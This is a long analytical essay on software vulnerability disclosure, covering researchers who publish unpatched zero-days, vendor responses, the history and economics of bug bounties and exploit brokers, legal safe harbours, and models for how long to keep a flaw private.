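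Critics were angrier about the data the group had collected. Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure told Prince that the group should have reported the flaw as soon as it had confirmed it, and that continuing to collect addresses should count as a crime. US prosecutors also treated it as a crime, and one member went to prison until an appeal court overturned his conviction in 2014 because the government had tried him in the wrong state. His punishment was far heavier than anything Ormandy faced, but it was a legal punishment for what the group took from AT&T's server rather than for how soon it told the public.

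### People with a grievance

From August 2018 to mid-2019, someone using the name SandboxEscaper published a series of Windows zero-days with working exploits and no warning to Microsoft. The first let an ordinary user gain full control of a computer, and attackers were using it within days. Microsoft later hired her, as former employee Kevin Beaumont noted in remarks that Notebookcheck reported in 2026. Her skills would be useful to a vendor, but others could conclude from the hire that embarrassing Microsoft wouldn't prevent them from working there.

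Beaumont brought this up because Microsoft was in a worse dispute. On 3 April 2026 a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse published an exploit for a flaw in Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, and accused Microsoft of having known what would happen. He published two more Defender exploits within days. Contropiano's *Il fragile patto di fiducia della cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw an intruder try all three against one business between 10 and 16 April, apparently without success. By late May the researcher had released six Windows exploits. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, reports that attackers used three of the six within days.

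On 27 May Microsoft condemned all six releases. It called publishing exploits for unpatched flaws "never justifiable" and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and those who enable them. By then GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, and its competitor GitLab had both banned the researcher, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure*.

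He kept publishing exploits despite all this. *Microsoft's bug-hunting nemesis extends vendetta with more zero-day attacks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported two more about two weeks after Microsoft's statement. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* reported his tenth zero-day in August. In November he published another, which lets an ordinary user take full control of some versions of Windows (Goodin, *Windows 0-day dropped by disgruntled researcher hands hackers System rights*).

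In September he gave his real name, Abdelhamid Naceri, and turned out to be a former employee of Microsoft in Germany (Kovacs, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*). He released another exploit shortly afterwards, so anonymity doesn't explain his persistence. In the account reported by the Russian magazine Xakep in *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026), he said that he had worked in Microsoft's own response centre, so he presumably knew the custom well. Microsoft dismissed him a few months before he expected permanent residence in Germany. He turned down a settlement because he wanted to stay in the country, fought the dismissal in a labour court, lost, and put the cost at more than $200,000. If that is right, Microsoft's disapproval could do him little further harm, and he was now publishing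 to harm Microsoft.

His version of events calls for some caution. He also claimed that Microsoft had deleted the account he used to report flaws and had never paid him, but nobody had verified this when Infosecurity Magazine published *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*. He later admitted that he had lied about Microsoft suing him.

The N-central case also began with a complaint about a vendor. Companies use N-central to manage other people's computers remotely, so someone who breaks into it may reach many networks at once. On Sunday 8 November 2026, a researcher published technical details and exploits for 33 alleged flaws in it. The next day its vendor, N-able, shut down the version it hosted and asked customers to switch off their own servers, according to Infobae's *Empresa de software N-able apaga su servicio en la nube* (2026). The researcher said he published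 because N-able had failed to fix flaws he had reported in another of its products. Infobae found no reply from the company on that point.

N-able responded quickly, and had seen no attacks when it first did so. By 12 November, attackers were targeting the flaws, according to *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the vendor had fixed seven flaws by 11 November.

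N-able (2026) complained that the flaws "were not responsibly disclosed". Two months earlier, its *N-central Security Update* (2026) had described two other flaws, which a third party reported through N-able's disclosure programme, as responsibly disclosed. Such praise and blame matter to a finder who wants a good reputation with the vendor, but this researcher had apparently given up on N-able before he published.

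Casey Ellis argued in May, in an essay that *Policy Pulse* summarises, that coordinated disclosure works because researchers choose it, and that it will eventually stop making sense for them. He was writing about Moksha, a researcher who had published flaws in Citrix software. Ellis separated that publication into four decisions: to go public, to allow no embargo, to withhold patches from the vendor, and to promote the result with showy branding. A vendor that condemns all four together can avoid discussing whether any was reasonable. The decisions in the N-central case can also be judged separately. Someone could sympathise with a researcher whose earlier reports went unfixed and still object to his publishing working exploits on a Sunday for software he hadn't complained about.

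### Shaming the vendor

Microsoft's statement of 27 May turned much of the anger onto the company. Many researchers read the line about the Digital Crimes Unit as a threat to prosecute people for publishing flaws. Katie Moussouris, who had started Microsoft's bug bounty programme, said the statement would make researchers distrust the company and leave everyone less safe, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher*. Beaumont called the situation a dumpster fire of Microsoft's own making, though he also said he did not support what Nightmare Eclipse had done.

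*Policy Pulse* reports that dozens of other researchers came forward within a day to describe their own bad experiences with Microsoft's response centre. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, told Tom's Hardware (*Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*) that Microsoft had replaced skilled staff with "flowchart followers" to save money. He suspected that it had closed the case because the researcher wouldn't supply a video of the exploit. That was a guess, but the number of similar complaints makes it easier to believe that something was wrong with how Microsoft handled reports.

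Microsoft then said that it did not intend to take legal action against people doing legitimate research, according to OffSeq's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*. The company softened its position under criticism, while the researcher kept publishing. This makes sense because Microsoft needs hundreds of researchers to keep reporting flaws, and he no longer seemed to need anything from Microsoft. A vendor's need for reports also limits how far it can punish anyone. In the statement that condemned the six releases, Microsoft promised to accept reports from anyone "regardless of past interactions or reputation". Refusing an offender's reports would leave its customers exposed.

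Project Zero pressures vendors more routinely, through the public list of new reports that it started in July 2025. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure to patch quickly but worried that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

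Google Project Zero also lists Google's own missed deadlines. On 3 November 2026 it listed six reports from that year as past their deadline and still unfixed. One concerned Samsung, and the other five concerned Google's Android and Pixel products. Two of the Pixel reports dated from 17 March, so they were 141 days overdue. This partly answers the charge of bias. It also means that months of public listing had not got these flaws fixed, even where Google was the late vendor.

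Most vendors did better. Of the 57 reports on the 2026 list that vendors had dealt with by that date, only three had taken more than 90 days. But vendors rarely missed the deadline before the listings began. They already faced the threat of having the technical details published, and we can't tell from these figures whether early listing added any pressure.

Shaming vendors can also distort their priorities. When Project Zero consulted vendors before tightening its policy in November 2026, they warned that an immediate change might make them fix the flaws it reported ahead of more severe ones, or lead some of them to stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Vendors have an interest in longer deadlines, but the first warning is plausible, because a company facing a published deadline for one flaw has an obvious reason to fix it before a more dangerous flaw that hasn't been publicised.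 And if deadlines become so short that nearly everyone misses them, missing one will no longer embarrass a vendor much.

### Exploits for flaws already patched

Researchers disagree much more about publishing exploits for flaws that the vendor has already fixed. The usual complaint about lack of warning doesn't apply, but many users won't have installed the patch.

Nick Hyatt argued in Dark Reading's *An Argument for Coordinated Disclosure of New Exploits* that researchers should wait before publishing exploits. His example was ScreenConnect, a remote-access program with a serious flaw that became public in 2024. Several security companies raced to publish exploits, some within two days of the announcement, which Hyatt thought gave customers far too little time to patch. He noted that the ransomware gang Conti had added researchers' exploits for an earlier Windows flaw to its own tools. He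 conceded that attackers could write their own exploits, but said researchers should "let them take the time to do so".

Hyatt acknowledged that researchers publish anyway because being first brings attention, which can lead to job offers and teaching work, especially for independent researchers. Here professional reputation pushes people towards publication. Potential customers may see a company that waits a month as slow, even if Hyatt may see it as responsible.

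The case for publishing depends partly on how much attackers can learn from the patch. They can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Project Zero stopped waiting 30 days after a patch to publish details because attackers could now reconstruct them almost immediately. If most attackers can do this, withholding the details mainly keeps them from defenders, but if only the most skilled can do it quickly, a delay still protects people from everyone else. A working exploit also saves an attacker more work than a description does, so one can agree with Project Zero about details and with Hyatt about exploits.

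In March 2021, a researcher posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub for flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, about a week after Microsoft had released patches. Many servers were still unpatched, and attackers were breaking into them on a large scale. GitHub removed the code within hours, citing the ongoing attacks. Critics replied that a patch was already available, and that the removal looked like favouritism because Microsoft owns GitHub, which hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' software.

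Attacks were under way before the code appeared, so nobody can say how much harm it added or how much its removal prevented. GitHub invited comments and revised its policy that June to expressly allow exploits and other security research that could serve both attack and defence. It kept the right to restrict such material to disrupt an ongoing attack that used GitHub itself to deliver exploits or malware, and it let affected users appeal. This ground for removal was narrower than the one GitHub gave in March, which required only that attackers were exploiting the flaws somewhere.

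The policy made a platform's decisions more predictable but didn't settle what researchers should do. The same suspicion still returned in 2026, when GitHub banned Nightmare Eclipse without giving its reasons. Tom's Hardware thought the ban looked bad and did nothing for security because the code was already circulating. Removing an exploit can make it harder for a casual attacker to find, but it doesn't delete copies other people have already made.

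### Who has something to lose?

Shame seems to work best among professionals who expect to need each other again. Jose Nazario, who managed security research at Arbor Networks, told CRN that he had "severed professional ties" with researchers who gave vendors only a few days' notice or announced bugs on a Friday afternoon. A researcher who hoped to work with him would have had a reason to wait, however the vendor behaved.

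Security companies have more to lose, because some of them receive early notice of other people's discoveries. On 17 November 2026, Space Rogue, a veteran of the L0pht hacker group, attacked companies that had published a flaw about six hours before its embargo ended, when the vendor had not yet released a patch. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) accused them of putting clicks ahead of users and warned that people remember who can't be trusted. His employer, Semgrep, had kept the embargo and prepared protections for its customers, so the early publication had harmed it too. Still, his warning is credible, because people who share advance notice can leave an untrustworthy company out next time, and its customers will then get protection later than a competitor's customers.

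It is harder to see what anyone could withhold from the pseudonymous researcher known as "bikini". In June 2026 bikini began publishing exploits for open-source software, eventually more than 30, without telling its maintainers. Bikini had used coordinated disclosure before. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, the aim was to help people learn and draw them into the field, and old flaws in outdated software would do that less well. SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* reports that attackers were soon using at least two of the flaws.

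The GitHub collection later disappeared. The formal record of the most serious flaw credits another researcher, Tristan Madani, who had reported it through the usual channels. Losing that credit would be a penalty for someone building a career, but Bikini had invited other people to register the flaws.

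## What did bug bounties and legal protection change?

Until the mid-2000s, most people who reported a flaw privately did so without pay, and a few received legal threats from the vendor. Today a finder may get a payment and a written promise that the vendor won't sue. Both give people a reason to report privately that doesn't depend on what colleagues think of them. The vendor usually sets the conditions for both.

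### Paying for reports

In 1983 the company Hunter & Ready promised a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system, according to *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, the first part of an oral history of bug bounties (Fisher, 2021). Few other companies did the same.

In October 1995 Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, offered $1,000 for a "severe" security flaw in the test version of its new browser. The finders of other severe bugs went into a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. Three weeks earlier, an internet provider in Berkeley had announced its own reward for flaws in software advertised as secure, as sameer (1995) explained in *Community ConneXion Offers Reward for Exposing Encryption Flaws*. Two researchers had just shown how to break Netscape's encryption in 25 seconds.

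The pseudonymous Alice de 'nonymous (1995) criticized the bounty in *Bugs Bounty*, a post to the cypherpunks mailing list, whose members promoted privacy through encryption. She calculated that all 50 mugs cost about as much as one Netscape share. She also objected that Netscape alone decided what was severe, claimed ownership of every entry and didn't promise to answer questions. She then published what she considered a security hole, which she had written to Netscape about only the previous afternoon. In the rules she quoted, Netscape didn't ask finders to keep quiet. It paid people for being first to report a bug, and it seems they could have taken the money and published as well.

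Payment became more regular when security companies began buying flaws in other companies' products. iDefense started doing so in 2002. It bought a flaw, reported it to the vendor, and gave its own customers early information about it. Pedram Amini, who checked the submissions, told Fisher that iDefense recruited sellers by searching Bugtraq and Full Disclosure for people who had already published advisories. Some of them sent in junk at first, and the company paid anyway to show that the offer was real. The Zero Day Initiative, which the network security company TippingPoint set up in 2005, worked much the same way. Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004) announced a payment of $500 for each critical flaw in the software behind Firefox, funded by outside donors.

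In 2007 Apple's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter to a researcher who was due to speak about flaws in Apple's products at CanSecWest, a conference in Vancouver. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, was so annoyed that he put a MacBook in a room, invited reporters, and promised the laptop to the first person who broke into it. The Zero Day Initiative offered $10,000 for the details of the flaw used to win. Dino Dai Zovi, who found it, had entered only for the credit and let a friend keep the laptop.

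Charlie Miller, who won the contest in later years, once arrived with two exploits for Apple's browser, but the rules let him win with only one. He saw nothing to gain from reporting the other, so he kept it for a year and then won with it. Amini recalled three researchers in different parts of the world submitting the same bug at around the same time, so someone else may also have had Miller's.

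In 2009 Miller, Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign reading "No More Free Bugs" at CanSecWest. They objected that vendors paid employees for the same work that outsiders did for free. People soon called them extortionists, which is what rain forest puppy had worried about when he discouraged payment in 2000. Miller told Fisher that many researchers did stop reporting bugs. But after nine months Miller decided the protest had failed, because vendors that received fewer reports had fewer patches to release, which made their software look safer.

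Google started paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010. Chris Evans, who ran the programme, recalled in *Uprising in the Valley*, the second part of Decipher's oral history, that nobody at Google opposed it and that the hard part was getting a large corporation to pay individuals. Facebook followed in 2011. The year before, it had hired professional testers for 52 tests, which found about 80 vulnerabilities. Its bounty opened on a Friday and brought in about 300 confirmed vulnerabilities by Monday morning.

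Microsoft resisted paying bounties for longer. One of its executives told the press in 2008 that the company would never pay for vulnerability information while he worked there. Katie Moussouris spent three years persuading the company to change its position, and it offered its first bounty in 2013, according to CyberCureMe's *Bug Bounty Guru Katie Moussouris Will Help Hackers and Companies Play Nice*. By then Google had embarrassed Microsoft by paying $5,000 for a Windows flaw that someone had used in an attack on Chrome.

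Most companies could not run a programme like Google's. Casey Ellis founded Bugcrowd after his customers told him they didn't trust hackers, couldn't correspond with the whole internet, and didn't know how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. Alex Rice left Facebook and co-founded HackerOne. His co-founders included a group of Dutch testers who had found a flaw at each of 100 technology companies and tried to report them all, with very little success. Both platforms receive and sort reports for their clients and pass on the payments. AI developers now use bounties too, including for flaws in their models.

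### One finder's choice

A zero-click iPhone exploit lets someone take over the phone without its owner touching anything, for example by sending it a doctored picture. Apple offers $2 million for one, according to *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025). The finder could instead sell it to an exploit broker, a company that buys exploits and resells them without telling the vendor. One broker, Crowdfense, published a price list in 2024 that offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits. 9to5Mac reported that such brokers say they usually resell to government agencies and their contractors.

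| | Apple's bounty | Crowdfense |
|---|---|---|
| Published price | Up to $2 million, before bonuses | $5 million to $7 million |
| Public credit | Yes, once Apple has released a fix | None |
| Silence | Until the fix | As long as the exploit is worth anything |
| Main legal risk | Breaking Apple's rules during the research | Export controls, sanctions, and what the buyer does |
| Effect on iPhone owners | They get a patch | They stay exposed |

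The middle of the broker's price range, $6 million, is three times what Apple pays. But brokers commonly pay in instalments and stop if the flaw gets fixed. If Crowdfense paid $2 million at once and $2 million at each of two later dates, and the flaw had a 50% chance of surviving each interval between payments, the finder could expect $3.5 million ($2 million + $1 million + $0.5 million). If someone else reported the flaw and it was fixed before the second payment, the finder would get the same $2 million that Apple would have paid, but no credit for the discovery.

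On these figures, the broker still pays more. Apple says that bonuses, such as the one for defeating the phone's Lockdown Mode, can take a reward past $5 million, but few exploits will qualify. Apple also decides what a report is worth. One commenter on Schneier's post complained that bounty operators find excuses to pay about a tenth of what they promise, though he gave no evidence. A finder who chooses Apple probably wants credit, cares who the exploit would be used against, or wants to be able to talk about the work.

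The legal risk of selling a vulnerability depends heavily on the buyer. Selling to a registered broker is lawful in many countries, although the seller may need an export licence. Dai Zovi told Fisher that anyone who sells to an anonymous criminal should assume they have become an accomplice to cybercrime, and that some of the people behind cybercrime kill people.

Vendors still pay less than brokers. Fortune (2016) reported that two brokers, Exodus and Zerodium, were offering $500,000 for an iPhone exploit the year Apple opened its programme with a top reward of $200,000. Both prices have since risen about tenfold or more, and brokers still offer at least two and a half times as much as Apple. Lucas Adamski, who directed security engineering at Mozilla, thought vendors didn't need to match brokers. He argued that brokers pay for exclusivity and a working attack, which takes a lot of extra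 work to build and may require the seller to be "a little ethically compromised". A vendor's smaller payment let people earn something from a bug without the extra work or the ethical compromise. His argument fits ordinary browser bugs better than Apple's top reward, which also requires the finder to build a working attack.

### Who gets the money, and what it buys

Most researchers never find a flaw that a spy would want. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 the year before, according to Heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. The 2025 average was about $22,900 per researcher. CyberMaterial reported that the largest single reward was $250,000, about 11 times that average, so the typical researcher presumably got much less than the average. These figures exclude people who found nothing.

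The platforms have far more members than contributors. A 2020 investigation by the magazine CSO, reproduced on dotat.at, reported that HackerOne had 600,000 registered accounts and 9,650 users who had submitted reports, or about 1.6%. Contributions were also uneven on Open Bug Bounty, a site where volunteers report flaws in other people's websites and the owners don't have to pay. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, studied nearly 160,000 reports there and found that the most productive hackers submitted far more than the rest.

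For *Bounty Everything* (2022), Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers and described bounty work as piecework. The company pays for each bug it accepts, on terms that vary by company, and the hackers have none of the job security of its own security staff. A hacker who searches for two weeks and finds nothing earns nothing, and neither, usually, does one who reports a flaw an hour after someone else, so hackers bear a risk that an employer would otherwise bear. Ellis and Stevens also argue that a badly designed bounty helps a company keep releasing faulty software quickly and rely on cheap outsiders to find the flaws afterwards.

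Hack the Pentagon, the US Defense Department's first bug bounty, drew more than 1,400 participants in 2016 and cost about $150,000, half of it paid in bounties, according to The New Inquiry's *Hackers Gonna Hack*. The bounties averaged around $54 per participant. The department estimated that an outside firm would have cost it over $1 million.

Many hunters say they accept these terms willingly. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) asked 159 of them to rate what mattered, and they rated money and the chance to learn highest. Their worst problems were disputes with vendors and vendors who didn't respond. The survey reached people who were hunting bounties, so it can't show how many had tried it and given up.

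The other criticism is that the payment buys silence. Jonathan Leitschuh, who found a serious flaw in the video-call program Zoom in 2019, turned down a bounty because its terms would have restricted what he could publish. He went public, and Zoom fixed the flaw after a lot of bad press. Schneier's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* quotes his complaint to CSO that the platforms don't hold companies to a 90-day deadline. Moussouris, who had been HackerOne's chief policy officer, was among the experts who called the platforms' effect on disclosure a "perversion". binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026) compared the rules of five platforms and made the same criticism. It found that on most of them nothing happens to a vendor who leaves a flaw unfixed, and the finder still has to keep quiet.

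If that is right, some bounties undo part of what rain forest puppy and others had won by 2000, because a finder who accepts a platform's terms has often given up the right to threaten publication. But a company can pay bounties without restricting publication. Evans said that Google did so, that it encouraged good write-ups, and that "money wasn't used to buy silence". Other companies leave some room for bargaining. In *The platformization of cybersecurity*, a set of interviews with 13 people who run bounty programmes for companies, negotiating disclosure dates with hackers was a regular part of the job.

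### When reports cost nothing to write

A bounty also gives people a reason to send in guesses. This did little harm while a plausible report took days to write, but by 2025 an AI model could produce one in minutes. The project behind curl, a free data-transfer tool used inside a huge number of other products, had paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, its founder Daniel Stenberg told The Stack. That is around $1,150 each. If one report in 20 is real, senders earn a little under $60 per report on average, which is good pay if a report takes a few minutes rather than a day.

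Stenberg told Computer Weekly, in *Vulnerability reports*, that more than 15% of submissions used to be genuine, and that the share fell below 5% in 2025 while the number of reports doubled. Early in 2026 his team received seven reports in 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability. He had asked people to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banned users came back under new names. Public shaming helped a bit, according to the Linux news site LWN. He closed the bounty at the end of January 2026, and TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice of the closure.

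The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which Stenberg (2026) admitted was a mistake in *curl security moves again*. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying bounties. By April the junk reports had mostly stopped. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the number of reports had doubled again, that nearly all of them now showed signs of AI, and that the share confirmed was back to about 15% or 16%.

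Stenberg doesn't think curl drove off opportunists by ending the payments. Asked what curl had done, he replied under his username, bagder (2026), that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the payments may still have helped, since he was answering a question about the weeks after the bounty had already gone. Better tools didn't solve the problem everywhere. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source bounty because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Intel also suspended its bounty but hadn't confirmed the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

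### From lawsuits to safe harbours

In July 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at ISS, was due to show the Black Hat conference how an attacker could run programs on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he planned to use, but ISS and Cisco still tried to stop the talk, and Cisco's staff tore his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway. The companies took him to court, and he settled by agreeing not to discuss the subject again. Lynn had followed coordinated disclosure by waiting for the patch, but this did not protect him from legal action.

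Dai Zovi remembered lawsuits of this kind as a reason for paying bounties. A stranger who sends a company an unrequested report has no lawyer and no agreement with it. If the company has invited reports and set a price, the two sides have something like a contract, and both know which systems the finder may test. Facebook had made a similar promise before it paid bounties. Its security team drafted a disclosure policy with Marcia Hofmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, on the principle that "it has to be safe to submit here".

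Lawyers call such a promise a safe harbour. The company agrees not to sue people who test the listed systems in good faith and follow its rules. The promise binds only that company, so a finder who strays into a supplier's system isn't protected and could be in serious danger. The New Inquiry reported that in May 2016 the FBI raided the home of a dental technician who had tried to warn a software company that patients' records were exposed. The same year, according to USDS's *Hacking the Pentagon*, the Defense Department adopted its first disclosure policy, which gave people a lawful way to report flaws in its public websites. In 2020 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies with a safe harbour.

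Two American statutes caused most of researchers' legal worries. One of them, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids people to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works. Nearly all software is copyrighted, so a researcher could break the law by examining a car or insulin pump they owned. The Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for good-faith security research in 2015 and widened it in 2018 to cover more kinds of device. Most of the 2015 exemption took effect a year after it was granted. The exemption must be renewed every three years, and it doesn't allow anyone to distribute tools for breaking the locks.

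The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. The department's definition covers people who test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. The definition doesn't set a deadline or require private reporting, so a finder who publishes at once could in principle be covered. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits, and a later administration can withdraw it.

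These changes mostly removed threats against finders. The EU has gone further and put duties on vendors. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Suppose the vendor of the photo viewer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are exploiting its missing check. The vendor must send an early warning to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. Critics objected that a central collection of unpatched flaws would be a tempting target for spies. The reporting duty doesn't apply if nobody is exploiting the flaw, so the finder and vendor still have to work out the timing themselves.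 From December 2027, manufacturers will also need a policy on coordinated disclosure.

China regulates finders as well. Under rules in force since September 2021, vendors must report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Finders may not publish details before a fix without official agreement, so they can no longer threaten a slow vendor with publication. They also may not share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the vendor.

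### Did money create the norm?

The dates mostly suggest that payment did not start the practice of reporting flaws privately. CERT/CC took private reports without payment from 1988. RFPolicy and CERT/CC's 45-day rule both date from 2000, two years before iDefense bought its first flaw, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft began to pay only between 2010 and 2013. In 2010, when Google's own programme was a few months old, its security team already thought private reporting was the more common practice. Netscape offered payment earlier, but for years almost no other company did, and its terms do not seem to have addressed secrecy.

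The "No More Free Bugs" protest supports the same conclusion. The protesters could threaten to stop giving vendors free reports only because researchers had been doing so for years. Legal protection came even later, so people risked lawsuits for decades by reporting flaws.

Money brought in people whom the norm had not persuaded. iDefense deliberately sought out people who published on Bugtraq, and Miller left a flaw unreported for a year because he had nothing to gain from reporting it. The hunters in the 2023 survey ranked reputation among their least important motives, whereas Dai Zovi had entered a contest to show off. Some of these hunters might stop if the payments did. But curl received more reports after it stopped paying for them, and a larger share were real. AI had made those reports much easier to produce, so curl's experience is weak evidence of whether people would do hard work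 unpaid.

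## When does waiting before publication protect users?

In February 2015, organisations that published flaws on a deadline set different deadlines. CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days, Yahoo 90 and the Zero Day Initiative 120, according to Google (2015), which was defending its own 90-day deadline. Their reasons were similar: vendors need time to respond, and users need patches soon. Those reasons support having a deadline, but not choosing 45 days over 120.

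### The deadline as an economic problem

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the wait as an economic problem. A social planner, representing a public-interest body like CERT/CC, chooses how long to keep the flaw private, and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. Developing a patch faster costs the vendor more, but taking longer leaves customers open to attack. Customers bear most of the resulting loss, and the vendor loses only what it suffers through lost sales and a damaged reputation. A vendor with no deadline therefore typically releases its patch later than would be best for society as a whole.

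The planner can't write the patch, but it can make the vendor hurry by threatening to publish the flaw. Publication lets many more attackers use the flaw, which raises customers' losses and the vendor's share of them. If the planner publishes too early, though, the vendor can't finish in time and users face those attackers without a patch. The best date therefore lies between immediate publication and permanent silence, and in some cases it is the day the patch comes out. Arora and colleagues also found that more time doesn't always produce a better patch, and that the planner should allow less time if some users can protect themselves without one, for instance by switching off the faulty program.

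The case for waiting depends on three conditions. First, outsiders must rarely find the same flaw on their own, because secrecy doesn't protect users from an attacker who already knows about it. Second, the vendor must be able to fix the flaw in the time it gets, and must use that time to do so. Third, attackers must need a while to work out the flaw from the patch. Otherwise, users who install updates a week late gain little from the vendor's head start.

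*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a later paper, focuses on the attacker. In its model, a hacker looks for unknown flaws, vendors release updates that also reveal the flaws they fix, and users decide whether an update is worth installing. Disclosure can be the best policy only if searching takes the hacker little effort, because an update is less useful to a hacker who would soon have found the flaw anyway than to one who would have had to search for years. AI has made searching much easier, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

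### What vendors do with the time

Before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers spent over a decade reporting flaws and letting vendors choose when to publish. Project Zero says that many fixes took more than six months and some never came, though it gives no counts for those years. This is what one would expect from Arora and colleagues' model when vendors have no deadline.

In February 2015, Google's Project Zero began to offer vendors a 14-day grace period after its 90-day disclosure deadline. From then until July 2025, it handled 1,927 flaws under the 90-day rule. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 (3%) without a patch. Vendors therefore fixed four out of five of the 298 flaws still open on day 90 within the next two weeks, which suggests that many of them planned their work around the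 deadline.

Vendors did worse before the grace period. Subtracting these figures from Project Zero's lifetime totals leaves 204 flaws from that time, of which the team published 35, or 17%, without a patch. Some of the later improvement reflects a change in counting, because a vendor that was two days late now received an extension instead of being recorded as missing the deadline. But the improvement lasted. According to Security Magazine, Project Zero reported in January 2020 that 97.7% of flaws were fixed in time, close to the 97% for the whole decade.

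This evidence doesn't prove that the deadline made vendors faster. Google Project Zero mentions one vendor that responded 40% faster over seven years and another that doubled the regularity of its security updates, but it chose those examples itself. Vendors also had other reasons to hurry in those years, including more attacks and more people looking for bugs to earn bounties. The contrast with the previous decade is more persuasive, because the same company reported the flaws in both periods and vendors' habits changed a lot.

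Even a generous deadline can be too short. Google extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest wait was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor design flaws that no single company could fully fix.

For other projects, 90 days was far too long. GNOME, which makes a free desktop for Linux computers, used to keep reports private for up to 90 days. Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days* reports that GNOME's security coordinator, Michael Catanzaro, noticed that maintainers, the people who look after the code, typically either fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or missed the deadline. If he is right, the last two months of secrecy did almost nothing to protect GNOME's users. The project cut its limit to 30 days for reports made from 1 August 2026.

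Google Project Zero maintains that attackers gain little in the short run when a vendor misses the disclosure deadline and the finder publishes anyway. One of its reports usually covers only one of the several flaws that a real attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in. The patch also tends to arrive soon after the missed deadline. This argument is explicitly about small numbers, since the team was defending the publication of a few dozen unpatched flaws over a decade, and the same reasoning might not hold for a few hundred at once.

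### How likely is a second finder?

If outsiders find a particular flaw at a steady average rate of *r* times a year, the chance that at least one of them finds it within *t* years is 1 − e^(−rt). At an assumed rate of 0.06 times a year, the chance over 90 days (0.247 years) is about 1.5%. If the true rate is close to that, a vendor can take three months to patch the flaw with little risk that someone else will find it in that time.

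In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online store that let anyone check out for zero dollars. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. He wondered how many others had found it without reporting it.

If ten other people find a flaw in six weeks, the rate is about 87 a year, and someone else is almost certain to find it within 90 days. The risk to users then depends on whether any of those finders is hostile. If one in 50 is (another assumption), the chance that a hostile person finds the flaw is about 13% within 30 days, 25% within 60 days, and 35% within 90 days. At the old rate of 6% a year, with the same one in 50, the chance within 90 days is about 0.03%.

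The photo viewer shows how this changes the best deadline. Suppose its vendor needs at least 40 days to write a patch, uses all the time a longer deadline allows, and takes 200 days without a deadline. The table gives the expected number of days on which users have no patch and at least one hostile person knows about the flaw. Each day before publication counts as a fraction of a day, equal to the probability that a hostile outsider has found the flaw by then, and each day between publication and the patch counts as a whole day.

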